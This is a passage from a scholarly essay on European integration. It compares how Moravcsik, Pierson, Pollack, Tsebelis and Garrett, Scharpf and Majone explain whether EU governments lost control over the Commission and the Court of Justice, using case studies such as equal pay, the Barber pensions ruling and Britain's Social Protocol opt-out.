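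Moravcsik replied that he had set out to explain only the major bargains, and saw no reason for one theory to explain both diplomacy and gradual legal change. This is a fair defence of the book, but it limits what the book can show about control, since Pierson expects most gaps to open between bargains. Moravcsik also called his test of Pierson's claims preliminary, and said that a truly rigorous one would need detailed models of national economies and the world economy.

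In 2005 he made the same complaint about scholars on the other side, who believed the Commission had escaped control. They kept returning to a handful of cases, such as telecommunications, gender equality and some environmental laws of the 1970s, and paid less attention to the Commission's failures, including its attempts to use regional grants to impose its priorities on Scotland and elsewhere. Both criticisms seem right. To learn how often governments lose control, a researcher would have to choose a set of delegated powers without knowing how they turned out, and follow all of them.

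### The exception Moravcsik concedes

Moravcsik has accepted since 1993 that the Court of Justice does not fit the intergovernmentalist account. He wrote, in a passage Pierson quotes, that its decisions "clearly transcend what was initially foreseen and desired by most national governments". Nobody had expected the judges to turn the founding treaty into something like a constitution. He added that not every government would agree to the resulting system if asked, and pointed to the explicit limits that governments had placed on the Court at Maastricht.

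Saying that most governments neither foresaw nor wanted the Court's role concedes a lot about how that role arose. The statement that not all of them would agree to it now concedes much less, because a single unhappy government would make it true. A lasting gap in control would require that many governments wanted to take the power back and could not.

By 2005 Moravcsik was describing the Court as a rare case in which the older neofunctionalist claims had held up consistently. He warned against generalising from it because its rise depended on unusual conditions. National courts were independent and had their own reasons to apply European law; the European judges favoured integration; many firms and individuals had money at stake and were willing to sue; and governments could not respond immediately. He also noted that the obstacles to passing European laws gave the Court more freedom. Those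 obstacles are part of the Community's general design, so this source of freedom, at least, is not peculiar to the Court.

### How governments reacted when the costs appeared

Moravcsik made a further concession about the euro. In 2018 he wrote that it was hard to find a country that would join again if it could go back in time, yet none was leaving. The governments that created the currency knew there were risks, but they gave more weight to the early benefits, which were a more competitive currency for Germany and lower interest rates for countries with weaker currencies. From 2010 the costs were plain to everyone, but outside pressure, the short-term costs of leaving and the influence of those who benefited kept the members in. Moravcsik credits historical institutionalists with drawing attention to time horizons here.

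This is close to Pierson's account, but Moravcsik does not think the Central Bank escaped from the governments, since he sees it as serving the more powerful of them. A weaker member could be stuck with a policy it regretted while other governments still controlled the institution that ran it.

He regards the euro as exceptional because so much of the economy had adapted to it and because a country cannot leave it gradually. He argues that in other fields governments have been able to adjust arrangements they disliked. Governments have tended to make European institutions more intergovernmental over the past half-century, and on balance they have welcomed the change.

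### How governments wrote the next delegation

The founders of the Economic Community deliberately gave its executive less authority than the executive of the earlier Coal and Steel Community had. Governments later set up committees to oversee the Commission. After Maastricht they continued to cooperate in new fields, but Moravcsik (2007) points out in *The European Constitutional Settlement* that they worked largely outside the traditional institutions on defence, asylum and policing. The convention that drafted a European constitution in the early 2000s spent less than two days on proposals for new policies and adopted none of them.

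This record is strong evidence against any suggestion that governments drifted helplessly towards a European state, because they decided what to delegate next and on what terms. It gives less support to the claim that they were content with what they had already delegated. Governments that are satisfied with an arrangement usually offer the same terms again, so those that insisted on tighter terms had probably learned something from the earlier delegation. The terms might also be tighter because governments want more control over soldiers than over tariffs. The clearest comparison would be between two grants of the same kind of power, one made before an unwelcome result and one after it.

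Continued delegation is also ambiguous because governments may delegate more to repair a common policy that would be too damaging to abandon. New powers can therefore mean that governments are satisfied or that they have no better choice.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about how many governments must be unhappy before they count as having lost control. Moravcsik looks for policies that almost all member states consider poor but cannot change, and he finds few apart from the euro. Pierson's argument does not require such wide agreement. If eight of twelve governments want to withdraw a power and four refuse, the unanimity rule preserves it. By Pierson's reasoning the eight have lost control, but Moravcsik's test would not count this case.

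## Principal-agent and trustee accounts: control depends on the rules

Scholars who use the principal-agent model begin with the rules, because these determine how easily governments can take back a power they have granted. If a treaty required only eight of twelve votes, eight governments could do so, however long ago they had granted the power. Pollack (1995), in *Obedient Servant or Runaway Eurocracy?*, complained that neither neofunctionalists nor intergovernmentalists had worked out the conditions under which the Commission, the Court and the Parliament have independent influence. Pollack argues that an agent's independence varies with the means its principals have of controlling it and how difficult those means are to use. The same institution may be almost free in one field and closely controlled in another.

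### The means of control

When governments create an agent, they can limit the subjects it deals with, the legal instruments it uses and the procedures it follows. But an agent that may do only what its founders listed cannot respond to problems they did not foresee.

Writing these limits is a political contest. Kelemen, in *The Politics of Eurocratic Structure*, found that rivalry between the European institutions, more than administrative efficiency, decided how much power new European agencies received and who managed them. *Delegation of Powers in the European Union* attributes the weakness of these agencies, and the many controls on them, to the lack of a single principal. Disagreement among principals can therefore weaken an agent at its founding, when each principal insists on a safeguard, but it protects the agent once it has substantial powers.

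After delegating, governments need to know what the agent is doing. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, who studied the United States Congress, distinguished two ways of finding out. In "police patrols", principals routinely inspect the agent's work, which takes time and covers only a small part of what the agent does. "Fire alarms", which outsiders raise, require less work from the principals but depend on somebody noticing the problem and having a reason to complain.

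In the Community, committees of national officials do much of the work of monitoring the Commission. Some of these committees can only advise the Commission, while others can refer its decisions to the Council. Tsebelis and Garrett, in *The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union*, report that about 80 per cent of laws from 1987 to 1995 involved no such committee, and that about two-fifths of the rest involved one that could only advise. Committees that could refer decisions to the Council therefore covered little more than a tenth of legislation. Even when a committee did refer a decision, the Council needed a qualified majority to overrule the Commission.

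Governments that dislike what they find can cut the agent's budget, replace its leaders, pass a new law or revise its mandate. They can also grant less money than it requests. When Jacques Delors, the Commission's president, asked them in 1987 and 1988 to raise Community spending to 1.4 per cent of the Community's economic output, they allowed 1.2 per cent. Majone (2000) argues in *The Credibility Crisis of Community Regulation* that new powers can make the Community's institutions more fragile, partly because governments assign them tasks without providing the necessary resources. An institution may therefore be able to do less than its formal powers suggest.

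The power to appoint members can give governments less control than it seems to. National regulators send representatives to the committees that assess drugs for the European medicines agency. These members serve renewable three-year terms, so governments could replace anyone who displeased them. Majone reports that the committees nevertheless became more independent after the agency opened, because their members wanted an international reputation for good scientific work.

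Principals have to decide to impose a sanction, so an agent can escape one by keeping enough of them content. Pollack therefore expects governments to use the "nuclear option" of treaty revision only when an agent has flagrantly defied all of them.

### The Amsterdam Treaty

Pollack drew two predictions from this reasoning and compared them with the Treaty of Amsterdam, which governments negotiated in 1996 and 1997. He expected governments to attach new controls to any new powers, especially in sensitive fields. He also expected any government that tried to cut an agent's existing powers to fail, because it would need the consent of all the others.

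The treaty fits both predictions. It brought visas, asylum and immigration into the Community's ordinary legal framework, but with a five-year trial period in which the Commission would share the right to propose laws with the member states and the Council would decide by unanimity. After that, the Commission would gain the sole right to propose laws, but the Council would move to majority voting only if every government agreed.

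Governments gave the Court new powers on similar terms. In older fields, any national court could ask it what European law meant. On asylum and immigration, only the highest national courts could do so, and governments barred the Court from ruling on measures concerning law and order and internal security. For police cooperation, each country could decide whether its courts could refer questions to the Court.

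Pollack notes that lower courts had played a vital part in the growth of European law over the previous four decades. When governments granted the Court the same kind of power again, this time over immigration, they had seen what it did with the first grant, and they closed the route through lower courts. They may have wanted tighter terms because immigration is more sensitive than trade, but their choice of restriction suggests that they had learned from the first grant.

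Attempts to recover old powers failed. Several governments wanted to share the Commission's right to propose laws in existing fields, or to let the Council amend the Commission's proposals by qualified majority. Smaller states were prominent among those that refused, because they saw the Commission's exclusive right as insurance against domination by larger ones. A well-publicised British campaign to reduce the Court's powers also failed. These failures show that unhappy governments could not get their way, but not how many were unhappy, since the smaller states apparently liked the existing arrangement.

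What governments knew mattered as well as how they voted. Jean-Charles Leygues, who worked for Delors, recalled that in the negotiations of the mid-1980s governments "didn't believe that anything much would follow" from the decisions the Commission asked of them. By Maastricht, he said, they were looking for all the implications. His recollection supports Pierson's view that governments had failed to foresee the effects of the Single European Act, but it also shows that they could learn quickly. Governments had years to prepare for Amsterdam, and Pollack found little sign that the Commission, the Court or the Parliament had changed the outcome.

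Like Scharpf in his review of Moravcsik's book, Pollack warns that governments are at their strongest in treaty negotiations. The Commission's proposals have no special status there, and the Court and the Parliament are absent.

### A worked example

A numerical example shows the effect of the reversal rule. Suppose five governments must set the strictness of a common regulation on a ten-point scale. Their preferred levels are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. Each prefers a policy closer to its own level, and any of them may propose a change. A policy is safe if no alternative can attract enough votes to replace it.

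Under simple majority, three of the five governments can change the policy. If the policy stands at 6, the governments at 2, 4 and 5 will vote together to lower it. Only a policy at 5 will stay in place, because only two governments want to lower it and only two want to raise it.

If four of the five governments must agree to change a policy, a policy of 6 survives because only three want to lower it. At 6.5, the government at 6 would join them, and they would have enough votes to lower it. The same reasoning applies at the lower end, so any policy from 4 to 6 survives. Under unanimity, any policy from 2 to 8 survives, because changing it would move it further from either the government at 2 or the one at 8.

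Suppose the governments originally agreed on 5 and asked a court to interpret the regulation, and the judges would prefer 10. The safe range is the judges' zone of discretion, because they can move the policy anywhere within it without the governments reversing the change. If a simple majority is enough for a reversal, the judges have to leave the policy at 5. If a reversal needs four governments, they can move it as far as 6, and if it needs all five, as far as 8. At 8, four governments want the policy lowered, but the fifth has exactly what it wanted and blocks them.

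If a sixth country joins and wants 10, the safe range under unanimity widens to 2 to 10. The judges can then have the policy they want even if all five original members object. If five of the six votes were enough, the range would be 4 to 8. A newcomer that wanted 5 would not have widened the unanimity range, so the effect of enlargement depends on how much the new members differ from the old ones.

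The results change if only the agent may propose a new policy and the governments can only accept or reject it. In this version, the five original members again decide by simple majority, and the agent is a commission that also wants 10. A policy of 8 is now safe even though four governments want it lower, because the commission will not propose a reduction. For the same reason, a policy of 10 would be safe even though all five governments oppose it.

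The Community's actual rules are less extreme. Tsebelis and Garrett point out that the Commission must submit a proposal if the Council asks for one, and that the Council can amend it by unanimous vote. In the example, all five governments would agree to bring a policy of 10 down to 8, but the government at 8 would block any further amendment.

The commission can also use its monopoly to raise a policy. Suppose the policy is at 2 and the commission proposes a point just below 8. The government at 5 is slightly closer to that point than to 2, and the governments at 6 and 8 also prefer it, so the proposal passes with three votes. If four votes are needed, the commission also needs the government at 4, which will accept nothing above 6. Under unanimity, the government at 2 refuses any change.

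| Votes needed | Safe range if any government may propose | How far judges who want 10 can raise a policy by interpreting it | How far a commission that wants 10 can raise a policy of 2 by proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5 only | 5 | just under 8 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 to 6 | 6 | just under 6 |
| 5 of 5 | 2 to 8 | 8 | no change |

A stricter voting rule therefore helps an agent that interprets existing law, and it hinders an agent that needs governments to adopt new law.

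### Why deadlock among governments frees courts

Tsebelis and Garrett's history of the Community centers on the contrast between interpreting old law and proposing new law. Until 1987 governments could generally veto new laws they disliked, even where the treaty allowed majority voting, so the Council adopted relatively few. The Court could develop European law knowing that governments were unlikely to agree on a correction. The Commission had the same protection when it carried out laws, but it had few to carry out, and the vetoes made its right to propose laws almost useless.

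After the Single European Act, a qualified majority could pass a new law to correct the Court's reading of an old one. Tsebelis and Garrett therefore expect the judges to have become more cautious about ordinary legislation, but not about the treaty, because reversing the Court's readings of it still required unanimity. They cite the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who found that the Court had been most active while governments were deadlocked and less active afterwards. This fits their theory, but governments also became keener on integration in the mid-1980s, which could have made an active Court less necessary.

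The Commission's freedom in carrying out each law should have shrunk too, but few researchers have found a decline in its administrative power. Tsebelis and Garrett attribute this to the many new laws for the common market, which gave the Commission many more occasions to use its narrower freedom. They also predicted that the agents' freedom would grow again as more laws required the Parliament's consent, because two bodies that often disagreed would then have to agree on any correction.

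The model assumes that the agent knows what every government wants and that governments can easily find out what the agent has done. Real judges sometimes guess wrong, as in Tsebelis and Garrett's own example of the pensions ruling that governments limited at Maastricht. Governments can also disobey a judgment, so a ruling may be risky even if no vote could reverse it. Tsebelis and Garrett cite Bernadette Kilroy's finding that the Court tended not to rule against certain coalitions of governments that had stated their position in a case.

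Governments may be unable to prevent this loss of control by writing stricter limits in advance, because they would have to agree on the limits. The more votes that requires, the less likely they are to succeed.

Time plays no part in the model. If the voting rule and the governments' wishes are the same, a court in its first year is as safe as one in its fiftieth. Pierson agrees that the voting rule protects the agent, but he expects the protection to grow as sunk costs accumulate. The two accounts differ on what happens after a change from unanimity to majority voting. On the rules-based account, governments would quickly reverse any old decision that a large enough majority dislikes. On Pierson's, many of these decisions could survive, because even governments that could now outvote the agent's supporters may fear the disruption.

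Tsebelis and Garrett also doubt that unintended consequences are as common as Pierson believes. They argue that governments mostly understood the procedures they created and corrected the details they got wrong. Their evidence comes mainly from the rules for making laws, where governments meant to shift power from the Commission to the Parliament and did so. They concede that treaties have effects far into the future, which makes it less plausible that the signatories knew everything relevant.

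### The joint-decision trap

Scharpf (1988), in *The Joint-Decision Trap*, started from German federalism. A constitutional reform in 1969 made the federal government and the states jointly responsible for building universities, subsidising industry in poor regions and modernising farms. These programmes needed, in effect, everyone's consent. The European Community worked in much the same way, since member governments took part directly in its decisions and had to agree almost unanimously. Scharpf summed up its record as "frustration without disintegration and resilience without progress".

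Scharpf argued that requiring unanimity is harmless only until governments adopt a common rule. Before then, no government will sign an agreement that leaves it worse off. Once the rule exists, no government may act alone, and a single government that benefits from the rule can prevent all the others from changing it when circumstances change. His main example was the Community's farm policy, which the countries that gained from it could refuse to reform.

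The trap depends on the default outcome, which is what happens if members cannot agree. Here the old policy continues, which favours its supporters. If the policy expired every five years unless all governments renewed it, the same unanimity rule would favour its opponents.

Governments could escape by adopting majority voting, but Scharpf argues that they have reason not to, because each would lose its veto and with it some of its influence. If they left the Community, they would lose the benefits of acting together. The existing arrangement produces poor policies, but for the governments themselves it is better than either more centralisation or a break-up. Governments could also escape by looking for the best common solution and settling separately who pays for it, but Scharpf found that in both Germany and the Community they usually bargained for advantage instead.

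Like Pierson, Scharpf concludes that governments can be stuck with arrangements they dislike, but he does not assume that they were short-sighted or surprised, or that anyone had adapted to the arrangements. His argument requires only a veto, a default that preserves existing rules, and governments that want to keep their influence. Time matters only because common rules accumulate, making more and more policy subject to a veto.

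In a 2006 essay reprinted in *Community and Autonomy* (2010), Scharpf stood by the basic argument but corrected it in two respects. One was that he had overlooked how the Commission can help governments agree. If N governments each have *a* concerns to protect, and each must check its concerns against those of every other, they must make N × (N − 1) × *a*² comparisons. For twelve governments with three concerns each, that is 12 × 11 × 9 = 1,188. A central body that drafts a proposal for all of them has to check it against only N × *a* = 36 concerns, so it may find a compromise that the governments would have missed. Scharpf thought this softened his conclusion only a little, because skilful drafting doesn't help when every possible solution would require an uncompensated sacrifice from somebody.

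Scharpf's more important correction was to admit that the original article had completely ignored the power of the Commission and the Court to make policy without agreement among governments. The European Central Bank later acquired the same power in monetary affairs. The vetoes that keep governments from legislating also keep them from correcting these agents.

The Commission can even use this freedom to get laws through the Council. In competition policy, it brought proceedings against public monopolies in some countries. Those governments then supported European laws opening the same services to competition everywhere. They could no longer keep their own markets closed as other countries did, so a common law had become more attractive to them.

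Scharpf is more pessimistic than Tsebelis and Garrett about correcting the Court's readings of ordinary laws. He thinks this is hardly easier than changing the treaty, because the Commission must propose the correction, a qualified majority of governments must support it, and the Parliament must usually agree. We can tell who is closer to the truth only by counting how often such readings have been overridden.

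### Trustees

Like intergovernmentalists, Giandomenico Majone starts from governments' need to make credible promises, but he argues that this need affects what kind of agent they should choose. A government needs an agent that shares its aims if it wants to save time, but one with different aims if it wants others to believe a promise. For example, a central bank that shared an elected government's wish to let prices rise before an election could not reassure anyone about inflation.

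Majone (2001), in *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance*, proposes governing such institutions on the principle of a trust. In law, a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit and must use independent judgment, even if the person who set up the trust objects.

Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, apply this idea to the European institutions, measuring an agent's zone of discretion as the powers it has received minus the controls its principals have kept. By this measure, they regard the Court as a trustee when it interprets the treaty and as closer to an agent when it interprets an ordinary law. The Commission is likewise a trustee when it enforces the treaty's competition rules and more of an agent when it carries out ordinary legislation.

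Alter (2008), in *Agents or Trustees?*, adds that trustees have different motives from agents. Governments choose trustees for their personal or professional reputation, give them authority to decide by their own judgment, and ask them to act on behalf of a third party. A judge who gave in to a threat could lose that reputation, and may prefer to accept the punishment. Governments that want to influence a court therefore try to keep disputes away from it, argue in public that it has misread the law, or refuse to comply.

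Alter also objects that principal-agent theory can accommodate almost any behaviour. Some scholars who use it have argued that governments control the European judges because they can decline to reappoint them after their short terms. Others have argued that the judges are independent because governments need unanimity to change the rules. Unless researchers say in advance which consideration counts for more, they can explain either obedience or defiance after the event.

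Pollack (2007) replies in *Principal-Agent Analysis and International Delegation* that the distinction between agents and trustees needlessly divides a continuum in two. Governments delegate for a range of motives, and institutions have varying degrees of discretion. If scholars define a trustee strictly, Pollack argues, they will find few real cases. In the worked example, judges protected by unanimity are agents with a wide zone of discretion, and we need no separate theory to explain why governments fail to reverse them. Thatcher and Stone Sweet admit that nobody has established where on the continuum an agent becomes a trustee.

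Pollack's reply deals well with formal independence but less well with Alter's claim about motives. Two courts with the same legal protection might behave differently if one cared mostly about reappointment and the other about its standing among lawyers. Both theories explain equally well why judges defy governments that need unanimity to respond, so a good test would be a field in which governments could easily punish the judges and had threatened to do so. If the judges still ruled against the governments, the judges' motives would matter as well as the voting rule.

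Evidence on the Commission fits poorly with Majone's argument that credibility requires independence. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of European laws and distinguished powers that governments had delegated to save effort from those they had delegated to make a commitment credible. On Majone's argument, the second group should have come with fewer constraints, but it generally came with more. These were powers under ordinary legislation, where Thatcher and Stone Sweet would expect the Commission to be an agent, so the finding does not apply to the Court's authority over the treaty. It does show that governments may want a credible commitment and still constrain the body that enforces it.

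In a book on delegation in the European Union, Franchino argues that ministers are reluctant to give the Commission extensive powers because its expertise is limited and its views are biased. They delegate more to it when they disagree among themselves and can decide by majority, because some of them then want to limit the freedom of national administrations.

If governments set up a trustee on purpose, we don't need short time horizons or unforeseen effects to explain why they cannot direct it later. On this point, the trustee view is closer to intergovernmentalism than to Pierson. But the theory works best for institutions such as the European Central Bank, whose independence the founders wrote into the treaty. The Court of Justice is a harder case, as even Moravcsik accepts, because Majone's reasoning cannot explain how an institution becomes a trustee when its founders did not intend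 it to. Thatcher and Stone Sweet accept that explanations based on the purposes of delegation deal poorly with change over time, and that historical institutionalists may have better tools for it.

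## Were the consequences foreseen? Equal pay and European social policy

Pierson tested his account on social policy because governments seemed especially unlikely to lose control there. Pensions and health care win votes, so ministers had good reason to keep them under national control. New European social laws generally needed unanimous consent, so a minister could praise the Commission's ambitious plans knowing that another government would block them. The trade unions and social democratic parties that most wanted such laws also had little influence from about 1980.

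Pierson nevertheless thought four developments had escaped governments' control: equal treatment of women and men, safety at work, social benefits for people who move between countries, and the Social Protocol of the Maastricht Treaty. The rival explanation for each is that governments knew what they were agreeing to.

### The equal pay clause

France asked for the clause on equal pay, which became Article 119 of the 1957 treaty. It had abolished a 10 per cent reduction in women's wages in 1946 and had written equal pay into its law on collective bargaining in 1950. French negotiators feared that firms in countries without such rules would undercut French industries that employed many women, especially textiles. Périvier, in *The Treaty of Rome and equality*, notes that a committee under the economist Bertil Ohlin had warned of such unfair competition in a 1956 report for the International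 Labour Organization. Citing Hoskyns's *Integrating Gender*, Périvier reports that the negotiators did not discuss women's rights or fair pay for women. There was some idealism too, since France and Belgium had already ratified an international convention on equal pay.

France had wanted the treaty to harmonise social policy much more widely. Germany resisted and largely won, and Pierson describes Article 119 as a face-saving concession to France. As evidence that the governments expected the article to have no effect, he cites the economic historian Alan Milward's *The European Rescue of the Nation-State* (1992) and Moravcsik's 1994 paper. Moravcsik's support is valuable because he generally argues that governments foresaw the results of their decisions.

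These accounts of France's motives do not fully agree. A government worried about its textile industry would want competitors to pay women more, so a clause without effect would be of little use to it. France may have hoped for more than it expected to get.

The treaty required each country to introduce equal pay during the first stage of the common market, which ended in December 1961. When the deadline arrived, the governments still disagreed about which jobs counted as equal work, and they adopted a resolution giving themselves more time. They evidently remembered the clause and expected compliance to cost something, but they assumed they could settle the timing among themselves. The Commission could have taken them to court for the delay but chose not to.

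The governments were wrong about who would be able to enforce the clause. Martinsen and Falkner (2011), in *Social Policy*, note that its wording placed the duty on each member state. None of the governments imagined in 1957 that workers would use it to overturn national laws and employment contracts. The Court made this possible in the 1960s by ruling that some treaty provisions gave individuals rights that national courts must protect.

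Article 119 had little legal effect for almost two decades, but people still took an interest in equal pay. *Women's Europeanist networks and the gendering of EEC labour policies* covers 1957 to 1974 and relies mostly on the archives of women's associations. It argues that the usual legal history explains little about how equal pay reached the Community's agenda.

### The directives and the Defrenne cases

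In February 1966, women at a munitions factory in Herstal, Belgium, went on strike for equal pay and stayed out until May. Belgian air hostesses were protesting too, and one of them, Gabrielle Defrenne, began a series of lawsuits. The first concerned pensions and failed in 1971, because the Court held that a pension scheme laid down by law did not count as pay. The second concerned wages, because the airline Sabena had paid Defrenne less than it paid men for the same job from 1963 to 1966.

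Meanwhile, ministers adopted three directives, European laws that oblige each country to change its own law. They dealt with equal pay (1975), equal treatment at work (1976) and social security (1978). Pierson regards them as an easy, symbolic response to the growing women's movements. He quotes an article by Hoskyns, who reported that national officials had said "time and again" in interviews that the negotiators had no idea how much force the directives would have.

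Officials have a reason to claim surprise when a law turns out to be expensive, and there are signs that ministers had some warning. According to Martinsen and Falkner, the Commission persuaded them partly by pointing to cases before the Court and to the high costs that employers, including governments, might otherwise face. Van der Vleuten (2007), in *The Price of Gender Equality*, gives a modified intergovernmentalist account in which governments weighed the economic costs of equality laws against the political and ideological costs. Both accounts fit the interviews if governments expected the directives to cost something but badly underestimated how much.

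The Court's file on the second Defrenne case, examined in *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project* (Tas, 2021), provides more direct evidence. Only the British and Irish governments submitted observations, and both argued that workers could not rely on Article 119 in court. The British government used a 1969 survey of firms in 13 industries to estimate that equal pay would add 3.5 per cent to the national wage bill, or well over £1,000 million. Ireland put the cost of back claims at about £40 million for its civil servants alone. By 1975, at least these two governments understood what equal pay might cost. Both had joined the Community only in 1973, so their figures do not show what the founders had expected.

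The Commission took a middle position, arguing that workers could rely on the clause against the state but not against private employers. In April 1976 the Court went further and ruled that they could rely on it against both. It also ruled that only workers who had already begun proceedings could claim for the years before the judgment. The advocate general, who advises the judges, had considered this limit unnecessary, but Tas thinks the British and Irish figures probably influenced it. If so, the judges took governments' costs into account even though only a unanimous treaty change could have overturned their reading of Article 119.

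In the third Defrenne judgment (1978), the Court refused to extend Article 119 from pay to other conditions of employment, but it recognised the elimination of sex discrimination as a general principle of Community law. Over the following years, the Court used the article and the directives to impose extensive changes on national law. A committee of the Irish parliament wrote in 1984 that the Community had brought about changes that might otherwise have taken decades. These included maternity leave and the end of the marriage bar, which had forced women to leave their jobs when they married.

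Pierson concludes that neither the founders nor the governments of the early 1990s can have wanted this outcome. His evidence is good for the founders but weaker for the later governments. Ministers became reluctant to adopt new equality directives after 1978, and more governments moved to the right after 1980, but they may have opposed further laws without wanting to repeal the existing ones. The Robert Schuman Foundation, in *Women and Europe*, counts 14 directives on equal treatment in employment since 1975, so governments continued to legislate in this area. Lombardo and Grundell (2026), in *Transformations of the European Union's Gender Regime over Time*, follow the policy from 1957 to 2024 and attribute its changes partly to a continuing contest between supporters and opponents of equality. A government that regrets a law may therefore be followed by one that welcomes it.

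Pierson also suggests that governments would have found it hard to publicly stop or reverse efforts towards equality. This obstacle does not depend on sunk costs or the voting rule. A minister might privately regret the Court's rulings but still not want to tell women voters that they should lose the rights they had won.

### Barber and the Barber Protocol

The largest cost came from occupational pensions, which employers provide for their staff. In 1986 the Court ruled that these pensions counted as pay. Governments quickly adopted a directive that let pension schemes postpone equal pension ages. But a directive cannot override the treaty, and the postponement ended with the next important case.

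The insurer Guardian Royal Exchange had made a man named Barber redundant at 52. Its scheme paid redundant women an immediate pension from 50 but men only from 55, so Barber had to wait for his normal pension at 62. On 17 May 1990 the Court held that this was unlawful. It again limited claims for the past, but the wording was unclear. The Law Gazette explained that equal treatment might apply only to pensions earned by work after that date, or to every pension payment made after it, including payments for work done decades earlier.

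Pierson cites estimates that full retroactivity would cost up to £40 billion in Britain and DM 35 billion in Germany. An official British estimate in Hansard (1992), the record of the British Parliament, was higher, at about £50 billion, or £4 billion a year if schemes spread the cost over up to 15 years. This estimate was based on schemes having to recalculate pensions already being paid and give both sexes the better terms for all past service. All these figures therefore describe the most expensive reading of the judgment, which the Court had not yet adopted.

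Employers lobbied intensively, and in December 1991 the governments, already negotiating the Maastricht Treaty, unanimously added what became known as the Barber Protocol. It provided that benefits earned by work before 17 May 1990 would not count as pay, except for people who had already begun a claim. For a man who worked for the same firm from May 1970 to May 2010, the most expensive reading would have guaranteed equal terms for all 40 years, but the Protocol guaranteed them only for the last 20. Allen (1991) complained in a British parliamentary motion, *Opting Out Of Equal Pensions*, that full equality would have to wait another 40 years.

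The Protocol did not reverse the main ruling that occupational pensions were pay. For work after 17 May 1990, schemes had to give men and women the better of the two sets of terms until they adopted equal ones. The Pensions Archive (2023), in *you remember some days more than others*, calls this period the "Barber window". According to Hansard, a British minister assured Parliament that the Protocol "does not overturn the judgment".

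The judges accepted the governments' reading in October 1993, before the Maastricht Treaty came into force. But a year later they ruled that the time limit did not cover the right to join a pension scheme. Workers whom a scheme had unlawfully excluded could claim membership back to April 1976, but they had to pay the missing contributions.

The Protocol fits both Pierson's account, which allows for such rare exceptions, and the rules-based one, since none of the governments wanted to pay for equal pensions retroactively. We can't tell from either account how the governments viewed equal pensions in the future. They may have accepted the principle, or some may have wanted to reverse it but lacked the votes.

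### Safety at work

The Single European Act allowed governments to adopt minimum standards for workers' health and safety by qualified majority. According to Martinsen and Falkner, the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, thought the provision too technical to matter. But its key terms were vague, so the other governments could use it to pass laws that Britain would have vetoed under other provisions. They passed limits on working hours, for example, as a health and safety measure. The political scientist Martin Rhodes called this tactic the "treaty base game", because it depends on choosing the treaty article with the most convenient voting rule.

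Pierson's evidence on the expert committees that drafted these laws comes from research by Volker Eichener. Many of the national experts came to Brussels because they wanted to develop new kinds of regulation. They combined the best practices of several countries, and the Commission promoted the most innovative proposals. The resulting standards were often higher than those of any single member state. The southern countries had the most to lose because their standards were low, but they had few specialists. Some of these specialists joined the committees' consensus, and the workload overwhelmed others.

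The voting rule explains why Britain could not stop these laws, but not why a majority wanted such high standards. A country with strict rules may gain by imposing them on its competitors, but the gain from a standard stricter than its own is less obvious. Eichener's account of the committees supplies the missing explanation. Even so, the laws needed a qualified majority of governments, which could have rejected them. Britain clearly misjudged the provision, and the southern governments may not have followed what their experts were accepting, but the majority that used the provision to limit working hours got the result it voted for.

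### Social benefits across borders

The founders did foresee one link between the common market and social policy. Workers would hesitate to move to another country if they lost their pension rights, so the 1957 treaty required governments to coordinate their social security systems. Governments had already made similar arrangements in earlier treaties, and this requirement caused little controversy.

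The results went much further than these arrangements. Migrants took their complaints to national courts, which referred them to the Court in Luxembourg. By the early 1990s the Court had decided more than three hundred cases on the coordination of benefits. Its caseload grew from 34 in 1968 to 553 in 1992, and social policy's share rose from 3.3 to 8.1 per cent. Governments could generally no longer reserve benefits for their own citizens or refuse to pay them to people living abroad. Germany dropped plans for a minimum pension in the 1980s partly because it might have had to pay the pension to foreigners who had worked there and then left.

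In Pierson's account, governments noticed the full effect only at the end of the 1980s. They then agreed unanimously to let countries restrict the payment of some benefits abroad. The rulings had accumulated slowly, and each one affected only a few people, which may explain why ministers took so little notice. But Pierson's evidence about what ministers expected is less direct here than for equal pay. He infers their expectations mainly from the lack of controversy at the start and the resistance later.

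Health care is a further test, because the main rulings came after Pierson wrote. In 1998 the Court decided two cases from Luxembourg, one about spectacles and one about dental treatment. It held that patients could obtain such goods and services in another member state without asking their health insurer first. It later extended market rules to hospitals, though countries could still require permission for hospital treatment under certain conditions. The German health minister, Horst Seehofer, called the first rulings revolutionary and a long-term threat to Germany's health system. Critics wanted a treaty amendment to exempt health care.

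Governments that all agree can amend the treaty, as they did after Barber, but they never did so to counter the Court's health rulings. Martinsen and Falkner call this a "court-decision trap", in which governments cannot undo the Court's rulings even when they all agree. The need for unanimity cannot explain the inaction, however, and Martinsen and Falkner themselves say that governments did not give the matter enough priority when they negotiated the Treaty of Nice. Barber had threatened employers with an enormous and immediate pensions bill, whereas the first health rulings concerned glasses and dental treatment, so governments could assume that the effects would stay small. By the time the Court ruled on hospital care, it had an established line of cases to build on. The rulings were plainly unwelcome, but governments did not try very hard to reverse them, so we cannot conclude that they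 were unable to.

### The Social Protocol and Britain's return

At Maastricht, most governments wanted to allow majority voting on more social questions, including working conditions. Everyone expected Britain to accept a weak version of this change, so the other eleven governments had drafted an ambitious version as a bargaining position that they planned to abandon. But the British prime minister, John Major, rejected every version, and the conference came close to collapse. At Delors's suggestion, the eleven adopted the ambitious draft among themselves, in a Social Protocol that left Britain out.

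Pierson argues that both sides were preoccupied with the short term. The eleven had made promises that they did not expect to keep. Major wanted to look tough to the right wing of the Conservative Party, although signing the weak version would have protected British autonomy better. By refusing, he risked letting the others make laws without Britain, which a future British government could accept in full by joining the Protocol. Pierson warned in 1994 that a single Labour victory would commit Britain for good, because a later government could not leave without causing a constitutional crisis.

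Labour won the May 1997 election and ended the opt-out. Britain then took on laws that the other member states had passed without it, including those on works councils and parental leave. The Conservatives returned to office in 2010, but Britain did not regain the opt-out and remained bound by these laws until it left the Union in 2020. Pierson's forecast was therefore right for as long as Britain remained a member.

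The forecast does not show that Major misunderstood the risk. Anyone could see that Labour might win an election and reverse the decision, and Major may have judged that a united party was worth that risk. Such a choice would still support Pierson's point about short time horizons. The opt-out may also have mattered less than Pierson suggests. Governments concluded the Amsterdam negotiations only weeks after Labour's victory, so the new government could have agreed to strengthen the weak clause then, even if Major had signed it.

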